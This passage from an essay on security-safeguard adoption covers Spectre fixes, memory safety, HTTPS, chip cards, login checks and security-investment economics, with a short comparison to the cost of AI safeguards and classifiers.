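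The fixes slowed computers less only after they were already in use. Newer processors avoid Meltdown in hardware, which is the main reason the slowdown for constant requests fell about tenfold. Ren and colleagues also patched two of Linux's security features and removed most of their overhead without weakening them, which suggests that nobody had tried very hard to reduce it before. JavaScript did not benefit from the newer processors, because they were still vulnerable to the attacks that its fixes address.

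Vendors don't automatically replace a fix when one that slows processors less becomes available. Randal (2023) argues in *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* that newer proposals give better protection with less slowdown, but vendors still mostly use the older fixes, which cover only a small subset of the Spectre variants. A vendor that has already shipped a fix has to do new work to replace it, and its customers may believe the problem is solved.

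### Making protections cheap first

The large companies took a slower approach to memory errors. Google (2025) estimated that it had around a billion lines of C++ code and concluded that bug-finding tools were not enough at that scale. It decided to write new code in safer languages where possible and to add protections to its existing code.

One of those protections is a check on array limits. Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) reports an average overhead of 0.30% across its services, compared with 67% for SoftBound. Much of the difference arises because SoftBound checks every pointer, while Google's version checks only the standard data structures in a C++ library. These already store their own size, so the program has no separate limits to look up. The compiler also removes checks it can prove unnecessary. Google's engineers cut the overhead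 from 0.35% to 0.30% by removing a single redundant check.

Google began using the checks in Chrome in 2022. For its servers, it first ran them in tests for more than a year and fixed hundreds of bugs, then extended them to live services over several months. The checks are now the default on its servers, though a very small number of components still opt out and some speed-critical code skips them after a safety review. Even a 0.3% slowdown was a substantial expense at Google's size, since a company with a million servers would need about 3,000 more to do the same work.

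The checks exposed more than 1,000 bugs, and Google expects them to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 a year. Crashes from invalid memory access fell by 30%. The checks also disrupted a practice attack by Google's own security staff. Google could compare these measurable benefits with the price of the servers, so it had a business reason to adopt the checks even without counting the harm a successful attack would do to users.

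Android's developers moved much of the memory checking from when a program runs to when it is compiled. They write a growing share of new code in Rust, whose compiler rejects most programs that could misuse memory. Programmers have to fix the rejected code once, and the finished program needs far fewer checks while it runs. Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Google concentrated on new code, so it didn't have to rewrite the existing system.

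*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Rust also saves Google time. Reviewers spend about 25% less time on Rust changes than on C++ changes, and developers have to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. If so, Rust has a negative development tax. Google compared changes of similar size written largely by the same programmers, but teams may have chosen Rust for jobs that suited it. Google also had to train people, and review times improved most between 2023 and 2024, perhaps because the team had become more experienced. A company that judged Rust by its first year could have concluded that it slows development.

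The post's claim that Rust code has a thousand times fewer memory vulnerabilities per line needs some caution, because it compares one near-miss in about 5 million lines of Rust with roughly 1,000 vulnerabilities per million lines of older C and C++. People have had much longer to find vulnerabilities in the older code. The true ratio could be much smaller and still justify switching to Rust.

Apple took the most expensive approach. Its *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, published in September 2025, describes hardware memory tagging in the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. The phone gives each block of memory a secret tag, and a program must present the matching tag to use the block. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so an access that runs past the end of one block into the next fails. The phone also changes a block's tag when it reuses the block, so old pointers to it stop working.

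The chip designer Arm published a tagging method in 2019 as a tool for finding bugs. Apple judged it too weak to stop attackers and worked with Arm on a stronger version, which came out in 2022. The project took Apple about five years and used chip area, processor speed and memory that Apple had set aside for it. Apple also reduced the number of checks. Its software already kept different types of data apart with little or no loss of speed, so the hardware tags only had to protect small blocks within each type. Engineers estimated how many checks remained and designed the chip to handle them.

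Apple's memory protection is always on for the core of the operating system and more than 70 other processes, and outside developers can choose it for their apps. Google had offered memory tagging on Android a year earlier, but only to people who joined a programme for users at high risk. Apple describes the effect on performance as minimal but gives no percentage to compare with Google's 0.3%. The protection also takes up chip area, which every buyer helps pay for even if the phone feels just as fast. Apple says the attacks it is meant to stop cost millions of dollars and target very few people, but the resulting reputation for security can help it sell phones to everyone else.

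A fix can remain too slow to adopt for years. In 2025, more than seven years after Spectre became public, Apple wrote that no consumer operating system had solved the flaw's first variant, because the general fixes took too much processor time. Apple's own fix uses almost no processor time, but it only makes the attack impractical in most cases.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Software engineers and AI developers have reduced overhead in similar ways. Google checks only part of its code's memory use, and Apple reserves its more demanding check for what a lighter one can't handle. Anthropic reduced the computation its classifiers need by sending only suspicious traffic to the larger one. Average slowdowns and average refusal rates can both hide large losses for some users.

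Vendors' fixes for Meltdown and Spectre added more than 5% overhead, as did at least one published version of Anthropic's classifiers, so firms don't always wait for overhead to fall below 5% before adopting a safeguard. The 5% threshold is a better guide to what firms will do when a protection is optional, the danger is familiar and nobody has promised customers that they already have the protection.

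A memory check is much easier to get right than a check on an AI's behaviour. A memory access is either within its limits or outside them, so a well-designed check has almost no false positives. Nobody can write an equally exact rule for identifying dangerous biology questions. A memory check also leaves a correct program's results unchanged, so a faster computer can make up for the lost speed, but it can't make up for an AI's refusal to answer a question.

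Software makers can also measure a safeguard's benefits and slowdowns. They count crashes and vulnerabilities, and for decades they have compared slowdowns using shared sets of test programs. AI developers have no agreed test, for example, for what they give up by keeping a model's reasoning readable. The benefit is even harder to measure if a safeguard is meant to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened.

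In both industries, a few suppliers set the defaults for enormous numbers of people. But a company can switch AI models far more easily than it can replace its processors, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. The larger difference is that an attacker who wants an AI's help can choose the developer with the weakest safeguards, while one who wants to break into an iPhone has to deal with whatever protections Apple built into the victim's phone.

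## Web encryption, payment cards and login checks

Web encryption, chips in payment cards and a second check at login were available for years before most American firms or their customers used them. Overhead kept some firms from adopting encryption, as it had with memory protection. But much of the growth in the use of these safeguards came after browsers, card networks, insurers and large platforms made it harder or more expensive to go without them.

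### Web encryption

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website and lets the browser check that it has reached the right site. Without it, someone on the same network can read the page or change it. The browser maker Netscape introduced HTTPS in the mid-1990s, mainly for payments and passwords, and for years most sites used it for little else.

Site owners worried about processor load, because a server has to do a slow calculation each time it opens an encrypted connection. Around 2010, one processor core could open 1,000 to 2,000 encrypted connections a second, but could answer more than 10,000 unencrypted requests. Google found that this mattered much less in practice, since opening connections is a small part of the work of running an email service. It made HTTPS the default for Gmail in January 2010 without adding any machines. ImperialViolet's *Overclocking SSL* (2010),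 a post on a Google engineer's blog, reported that encryption took up less than 1% of the processor load on the servers that handled users' connections.

Latency was a bigger problem, because a new encrypted connection needed up to two extra round trips between browser and server. For *The Cost of the "S" in HTTPS*, Naylor, Finamore and colleagues (2014) loaded 500 popular sites with and without encryption. On a 3G mobile connection, encryption added more than half a second to the load time of about 90% of them. Encryption also stopped network operators from keeping copies of popular files close to their customers. One mobile operator had been answering about 15% of requests from such copies, and it had no control over whether websites encrypted their traffic.

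Low overhead at Google was not enough to get its competitors to adopt encryption. Google itself had offered encryption only as an obscure option until attacks from China prompted it to make it the default, according to New America's *Case Study #1*. In October 2010 two programmers released Firesheep, a browser extension that let anyone on an open Wi-Fi network take over other people's accounts on sites such as Facebook. Gallagher's *Firesheep, three weeks later* lists four services that had protected their users by then, including GitHub and Dropbox. Hotmail, which had 300 million users, also added encryption, but only as an option that users had to find in their settings. Facebook made encryption optional in 2011 and the default for everyone in 2013.

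In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, exposed the agency's mass surveillance. New America argues that the resulting loss of customers' trust forced Google's competitors to follow Google's example. Yahoo, for instance, had offered encrypted email since 2013, but Access Now, a digital rights group, says the company turned it on by default only in January 2014, after reports about the service's lax security.

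Encryption was expensive for Netflix. Its servers mostly copy large video files to the network, so encrypting every byte adds a lot of processing. Writing for Netflix to a web standards group in October, Watson (2014) reported that HTTPS cut the servers' capacity by 30–53% and estimated the cost at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Six months later, after Netflix's engineers had improved the software, Watson (2015) called the cost significant but "well justified by the privacy returns for our users" and announced that Netflix would encrypt its video.

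The remaining overhead was far above 5%. Stewart and Long (2016) report in *Improving High-Bandwidth TLS in the FreeBSD Kernel* that one of Netflix's newest servers could send 93 gigabits a second unencrypted and 62 encrypted. At that rate, Netflix would need 50% more servers to send the same video encrypted. Reducing the overhead clearly helped, but Netflix expected to encrypt most viewing sessions by the end of 2016 even though the overhead was still large.

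For small sites, the obstacles to HTTPS were the price and work of getting the required certificate, a file in which an organisation that browsers trust vouches for the site's identity. In 2015 the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for one, according to *Let's Encrypt*, by Aas, Barnes and colleagues. Installing it often took an administrator more than an hour, and owners let about a fifth of certificates lapse. Let's Encrypt, run by a nonprofit, opened to the public in December 2015 with free certificates that software could request, install and renew. An earlier seller had offered free certificates for non-commercial sites but had not automated the work. About 200 hosting companies built Let's Encrypt into their services, so many site owners got encryption without doing anything. Running it cost about $3 million in 2018, the price of fewer than 17,000 certificates at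 the 2015 average.

The share of encrypted traffic rose throughout this period. These figures come from Naylor and colleagues; Let's Encrypt's parent organisation (ISRG, 2019); its director, Aas, in *Let's Encrypt has issued 1 billion certificates*; and Google's browser team, in *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025).

| Date | Encrypted share | Measured by | Events since the previous row |
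|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2012 | Under 22% of connections at one European internet provider | Naylor and colleagues | Gmail's new default and Firesheep (both 2010) |
| September 2014 | 44% of connections at the same provider | Naylor and colleagues | Facebook's new default and the Snowden disclosures (2013); Yahoo Mail's new default (2014) |
| December 2015 | 39% of page loads worldwide | ISRG | White House order covering federal websites (2015) |
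| June 2017 | 58% of page loads worldwide | Aas | Let's Encrypt opens; browsers warn about unencrypted password pages |
| 2019 | Over 80% of page loads worldwide | ISRG | Chrome labels all unencrypted pages "Not Secure" (2018) |
| About 2020 | 95–99% of page loads in Chrome | Thompson and colleagues | — |

(The apparent fall in 2015 comes from the change of measure.) More than half of page loads were still unencrypted almost six years after Gmail's switch, so processor load can't have been the main obstacle for most sites. Let's Encrypt also explains less of the later rise than its size suggests. By 2019 it had more valid certificates in use than all its competitors combined, but its certificates secured under 4% of new connections in a test version of Firefox, because the busiest sites mostly bought theirs elsewhere. Let's Encrypt helped small sites most, and they account for a small share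 of page loads.

*Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, by Felt, Barnes and colleagues, describes other pressures to encrypt during the same period. Google's search engine gave encrypted sites a slight advantage in its rankings, and in early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began warning people who typed passwords or card numbers into unencrypted pages. The federal order shows the effect of a mandate most clearly. 18F, a government technology team, found in *Tracking the US government's progress on moving HTTPS* (2017) that the share of executive branch sites using HTTPS had grown from a clear minority to a clear majority, overtaking the private sector.

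Chrome introduced its strongest measure only once few unencrypted sites were left. In October 2026 it began asking all users for permission before opening an unencrypted public site (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, 2026). In a trial the year before, the median user saw less than one of these warnings a week. In 2015 the same rule would have interrupted people constantly. Many would have switched browsers or learned to click through the warnings, as Claude Code's users did with permission prompts.

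### Chips in payment cards

A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working counterfeit card. A chip uses a secret key to compute a new code for each payment, which makes copied data much less useful. European banks and shops had largely switched to chips by the late 2000s, while American ones still relied on the stripe.

The main obstacle was that shops would have to pay for a protection that mostly benefited banks. A basic terminal cost a few hundred dollars, and large retailers also had to update their software and get the new system certified. The National Retail Federation, a trade group, put the total cost to American retailers at around $30 billion. But when someone used a counterfeit card in a shop, the bank that issued the real card usually took the loss.

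Visa announced in 2011 that it would change who paid for counterfeit card fraud in shops from 1 October 2015, and the other large networks adopted similar rules. From that date, the shop's side of the transaction bore the loss if a counterfeiter copied a chip card and used the copy at a terminal that could read only stripes. The bank that issued the card still paid if it had never issued a chip card or if the shop had a working chip terminal.

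Suppose a terminal costs a shop $200 a year and slower queues cost it another $300, but the terminal prevents $800 of losses from counterfeit cards. Before the shift, the shop would have spent $500 to save the bank $800. Afterwards, installing the terminal would save the shop $300, because the shop would otherwise bear the counterfeit losses itself.

Visa counted about 392,000 American merchant locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and 3.7 million by 2019, roughly 80% of storefronts. Visa, which was promoting chips, reported that counterfeit fraud at merchants that had completed the upgrade was 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. The fall across all shops was smaller, presumably because some counterfeiters had moved to shops that didn't accept chip cards.

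Some criminals moved online, where a chip can't help because the buyer only types in the card number. The Federal Reserve estimated that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Online retail sales grew by about 15% that year, so remote fraud would have risen by roughly $0.5 billion if it had kept pace with sales. The remaining rise of about $0.7 billion is close to the amount by which in-person fraud fell. This is consistent with most of that fraud having moved online, though one year's data isn't enough to prove it.

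Early chip payments could take ten seconds or more, and shoppers had to leave their cards in the terminal. In April 2016, six months after the liability shift, Visa introduced software that let shoppers remove their cards within about two seconds. As with the processor fixes, much of the work to speed up chip payments came after adoption had begun.

The new rule also penalised some shops that had tried to comply. B&R Supermarket, a Florida grocer, sued the card networks in 2016, saying it had bought chip terminals but was still waiting for certification. According to its complaint, it had to cover 88 disputed payments in the months after the shift, compared with four in the same period a year earlier. The networks gave petrol stations more time, because converting a pump is much more expensive than replacing a shop terminal. They postponed the stations' deadline from 2017 to 2020, and then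 to April 2021.

### A second check at login

Multi-factor authentication asks a user for something besides a password, usually a code or an approval on a phone, so a thief can't get in with the password alone. Microsoft researchers estimated in *How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?* (2023) that it cut the risk of account compromise by about 99% among the business accounts they studied. People who choose the extra check may be more careful in other ways, so the estimate may be too high, but the benefit is probably still large.

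Login checks mostly take up time and annoy people. If each of a firm's 1,000 employees spends 15 seconds on a check twice a day for 230 working days, they lose about 1,900 hours a year, roughly one full-time job. Employees who lose their phones also need help getting back in.

Few people used the extra login check when it was optional. A Google engineer disclosed in January 2018 that fewer than 10% of active Google accounts used it, although the company had offered it since 2011. At Twitter, the figure was 2.3% in the second half of 2020.

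Many more users adopted an extra login check when platforms enrolled them automatically or required it. Google automatically enrolled more than 150 million people in 2021 and later reported half as many compromised accounts in that group. About 16.5% of GitHub's active users had the extra check when the company announced a requirement in May 2022. Nearly 95% of the code contributors who received the requirement in 2023 enrolled. Contributors are more technical than the average user and had more to lose from being locked out, but the check was hardly any easier to use than before.

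Insurers applied similar pressure to businesses. After a wave of ransomware claims, American cyber insurance prices more than doubled in the year to the end of 2021, according to the broker Marsh. Many insurers began to require the extra login check before offering cover, particularly for remote access and administrators' accounts. In 2022 Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the firm had wrongly stated in its application that it used the check. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

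The 2024 attacks on customers of Snowflake, which stores and analyses other companies' data, showed how much damage can follow when a safeguard is optional. Attackers used passwords stolen by malware, some of them years earlier, to log in to accounts without an extra login check. Snowflake and Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, notified about 165 organisations that they might be affected. AT&T lost call and text records covering nearly all its mobile customers. Snowflake had offered the extra check, but users had to enrol themselves and administrators couldn't force them to.

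Snowflake stressed that no one had broken into its own systems, but still changed its product. In July 2024 it let administrators require a second login check, and that autumn it made the check the default for human users of new accounts. In December it announced a plan to end password-only logins for all human users. Most of the people harmed had never dealt with Snowflake, but headlines named the company, and its business customers could move their data elsewhere.

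### How much a firm should spend

The best-known model of this decision comes from the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). A firm faces a chance *v* of a breach that would cost it *L*. If it spends *z* on extra security, the chance falls to S(z). The firm chooses *z* to maximise:

net benefit = (v − S(z)) × L − z

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar. Gordon and Loeb studied two broad families of functions for S, in which each further dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. For both, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of *v* × *L*, the expected loss without the spending.

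In one of these families, every additional sum *h* halves the chance of a breach. The best amount to spend is then:

z = h × log₂(0.69 × v × L ÷ h)

If the formula gives a negative number, the firm should spend nothing. For a firm with a 20% chance of a $10 million breach, the expected loss is $2 million, and the answer depends on *h*:

| Cost of halving the risk | Best spending | Share of expected loss | Remaining chance of a breach |
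|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $379,000 | 19% | 1.4% |
| $500,000 | $736,000 | 37% | 7.2% |
| $1 million | $471,000 | 24% | 14.4% |
| $1.5 million | $0 | 0% | 20% |

The firm spends the most on security when it is moderately expensive, because a small budget removes nearly all the risk when security is cheap, and the firm is better off accepting the risk when security is very expensive.

The 37% limit does not always hold. Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that other plausible functions can justify spending half the expected loss, and under slightly looser conditions nearly all of it. For example, if a single, indivisible system costs $1.9 million and would eliminate the $2 million expected loss, the firm should buy it, even though it costs 95% of that loss. Chip terminals and login requirements are closer to this all-or-nothing purchase than to a budget that a firm can raise a dollar at a time.

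The original model also counts only the firm's own losses. If the same breach would cost outsiders another $90 million and halving the risk costs $500,000, the best amount to spend for the firm and outsiders combined is about $2.4 million, more than three times what the firm would choose for itself. Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues added these outside losses to the model in 2015. The original model also assumes that the firm knows the probabilities, that attackers don't respond to its defences, and that a breach won't bankrupt it. Because *z* is a sum of money, a firm has to put a price on slower logins or lost customers before it can use the formula.

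### What firms do after a breach

If managers learn from a breach that they had underestimated *v* or *L*, they should spend more afterwards. Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this in *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* by matching records of breaches to firms' job advertisements. They compared the change in job advertising at each breached firm with the change over the same period at firms that had not been breached. This removes the effects of fixed differences between firms and of trends common to all of them, but not the effect of anything else that happened to a firm around the time of its breach.

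After a breach, firms were only about two percentage points more likely to advertise a cybersecurity job. Including extra recruitment in public relations and law, the additional wages came to about $62,000 a year for the average firm. Firms often sought public relations staff before security staff. Job advertisements don't capture spending on software and consultants, so the total response was probably larger, but it doesn't look like a general change of priorities.

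Sung Choi and Eric Johnson found a similar concern with reputation at American hospitals. A breach was associated with 64% higher annual advertising spending, compared with similar hospitals that had not had one. Advertising doesn't protect patients' records, though hospitals may have good reason to reassure patients.

Another study of health organisations, by Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson (2014), found that security investments made before a breach were associated with fewer later failures than those made in response to one. Voluntary investments also did better than those regulators required. This is weak evidence against mandates, because organisations that invest early and voluntarily may simply be better run. But it is a reason to doubt that a firm forced to buy a protection will use it well.

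Security measures introduced after a breach can also harm people. Choi, Johnson and Christoph Lehmann (2019) compared heart care at more than 3,000 hospitals, some of which had suffered breaches. In the three years after a breach, patients with chest pain waited up to 2.7 minutes longer for an electrocardiogram, and up to 36 more of every 10,000 heart attack patients died within 30 days. The researchers suggested that new login procedures and other security measures had slowed clinicians down. They couldn't see which measures each hospital had introduced, so disruption from the breach itself may explain part of the delay.
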